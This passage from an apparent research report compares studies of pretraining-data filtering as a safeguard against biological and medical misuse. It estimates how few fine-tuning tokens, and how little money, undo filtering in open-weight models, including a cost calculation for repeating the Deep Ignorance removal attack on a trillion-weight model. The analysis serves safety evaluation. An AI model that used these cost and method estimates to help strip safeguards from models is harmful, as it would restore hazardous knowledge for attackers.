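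Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, saw the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved faster on viral proteins, so the gap widened. They cite another study that found this pattern in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

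It is much less clear that filtering becomes harder to undo as models get larger. In *DETER*, fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to cancel the effect of filtering, whether the model had 113 million weights or a billion.

| Study | Largest model | Removed subject | Effort needed to undo filtering as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | Falls as a share of pretraining |
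| *DETER* | 1 billion | Medicine | Stays at about 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Rises, to at most about $80 of computing |

The results on medicine agree better than they seem to. Two of the studies gave larger models more pretraining text, so the constant 100,000 tokens needed to undo the filter was a shrinking share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, which may be why they found that the share rose with model size. In all three studies, undoing the filter took little training in absolute terms.

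The 100,000 tokens in *DETER* are also hard to reconcile with the 300 million in Deep Ignorance. The models and subjects differ, but the difference in tests probably explains much of the gap. *DETER* counts filtering as undone once a model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. A model could reach that point largely by learning how such papers are written, before it learns many facts. Deep Ignorance tests factual knowledge directly. A claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless the test is also specified.

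*DETER* describes a method that may be stronger. It regularly interrupts normal pretraining to train the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For a model with a billion weights, fine-tuning then needed about 2.1 million tokens to restore the lost performance, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size.

All of these text models are much smaller than the leading ones. The trend suggests that a filtered frontier model would know much less about the removed subject than an unfiltered one, but it gives little reason to think that restoring the knowledge would be expensive for an attacker. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they can learn more from each document that the filter misses. The apparently weak effect of filtering in gpt-oss also suggests that the details of the filter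 matter a great deal. The success of Deep Ignorance therefore does not establish that a company's filter works if the company describes it in only one sentence of a model card.

### Whether trillion-weight open models solve the problem

Anyone can now download models with around a trillion weights, such as Mistral Large 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, so safety researchers are not limited to weak models when they study techniques applied after pretraining. A university group could apply refusal training, unlearning or a probe to one of these models and get a much better idea of how the technique would work on a leading closed model than it would from a weaker one.

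Existing models cannot be used to test a filter on pretraining data, because their developers have already chosen the training text. To test a filter at this scale, someone would have to pretrain a new model.

Running such a model is affordable for short periods. The main requirement is memory. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory, about 16 bytes per weight by a common rule of thumb, because the software also stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight. The table gives rough minimum costs for a trillion-weight model at the same rental prices.

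| Task | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it at 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 8 | $16–24 |
| Run it at 8 bits per weight | 1,000 GB | 16 | $32–48 |
| Train a small adapter on the 8-bit version | Over 1,000 GB | 16 or more | $32–48 or more |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 16,000 GB | 200 or more | $400–600 or more |

A week of experiments on the 4-bit version would cost about $2,700 to $4,000, which many research grants could cover. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning all of a Deep Ignorance model takes about 110 gigabytes of memory, and O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks on two chips.

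The calculations involved in fine-tuning a trillion-weight model are surprisingly cheap. These models are usually mixtures of experts, so suppose that one uses 40 billion weights for each token. Repeating the Deep Ignorance attack, with its 305 million tokens, would take:

*6 × 40 billion × 305 million ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations*

At the speed the Deep Ignorance team reached in training, this is about 36 H100-hours, or roughly $70 to $110. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would cost around $1,000. The difficulty would be renting at least 200 chips at once and getting them to work together. Each day spent fixing the software would cost $10,000 to $14,000 in rent, even if no training took place.

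Training an adapter avoids most of this expense but is a more limited test. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models both by training adapters and by fine-tuning all the weights. A group that can afford only adapters might report that a safeguard held when full fine-tuning would have broken it.

Tse and colleagues see a safety benefit in the large amount of computing and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, because it means the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The same requirements reduce the number of independent researchers who can check whether such a model's safeguards work.
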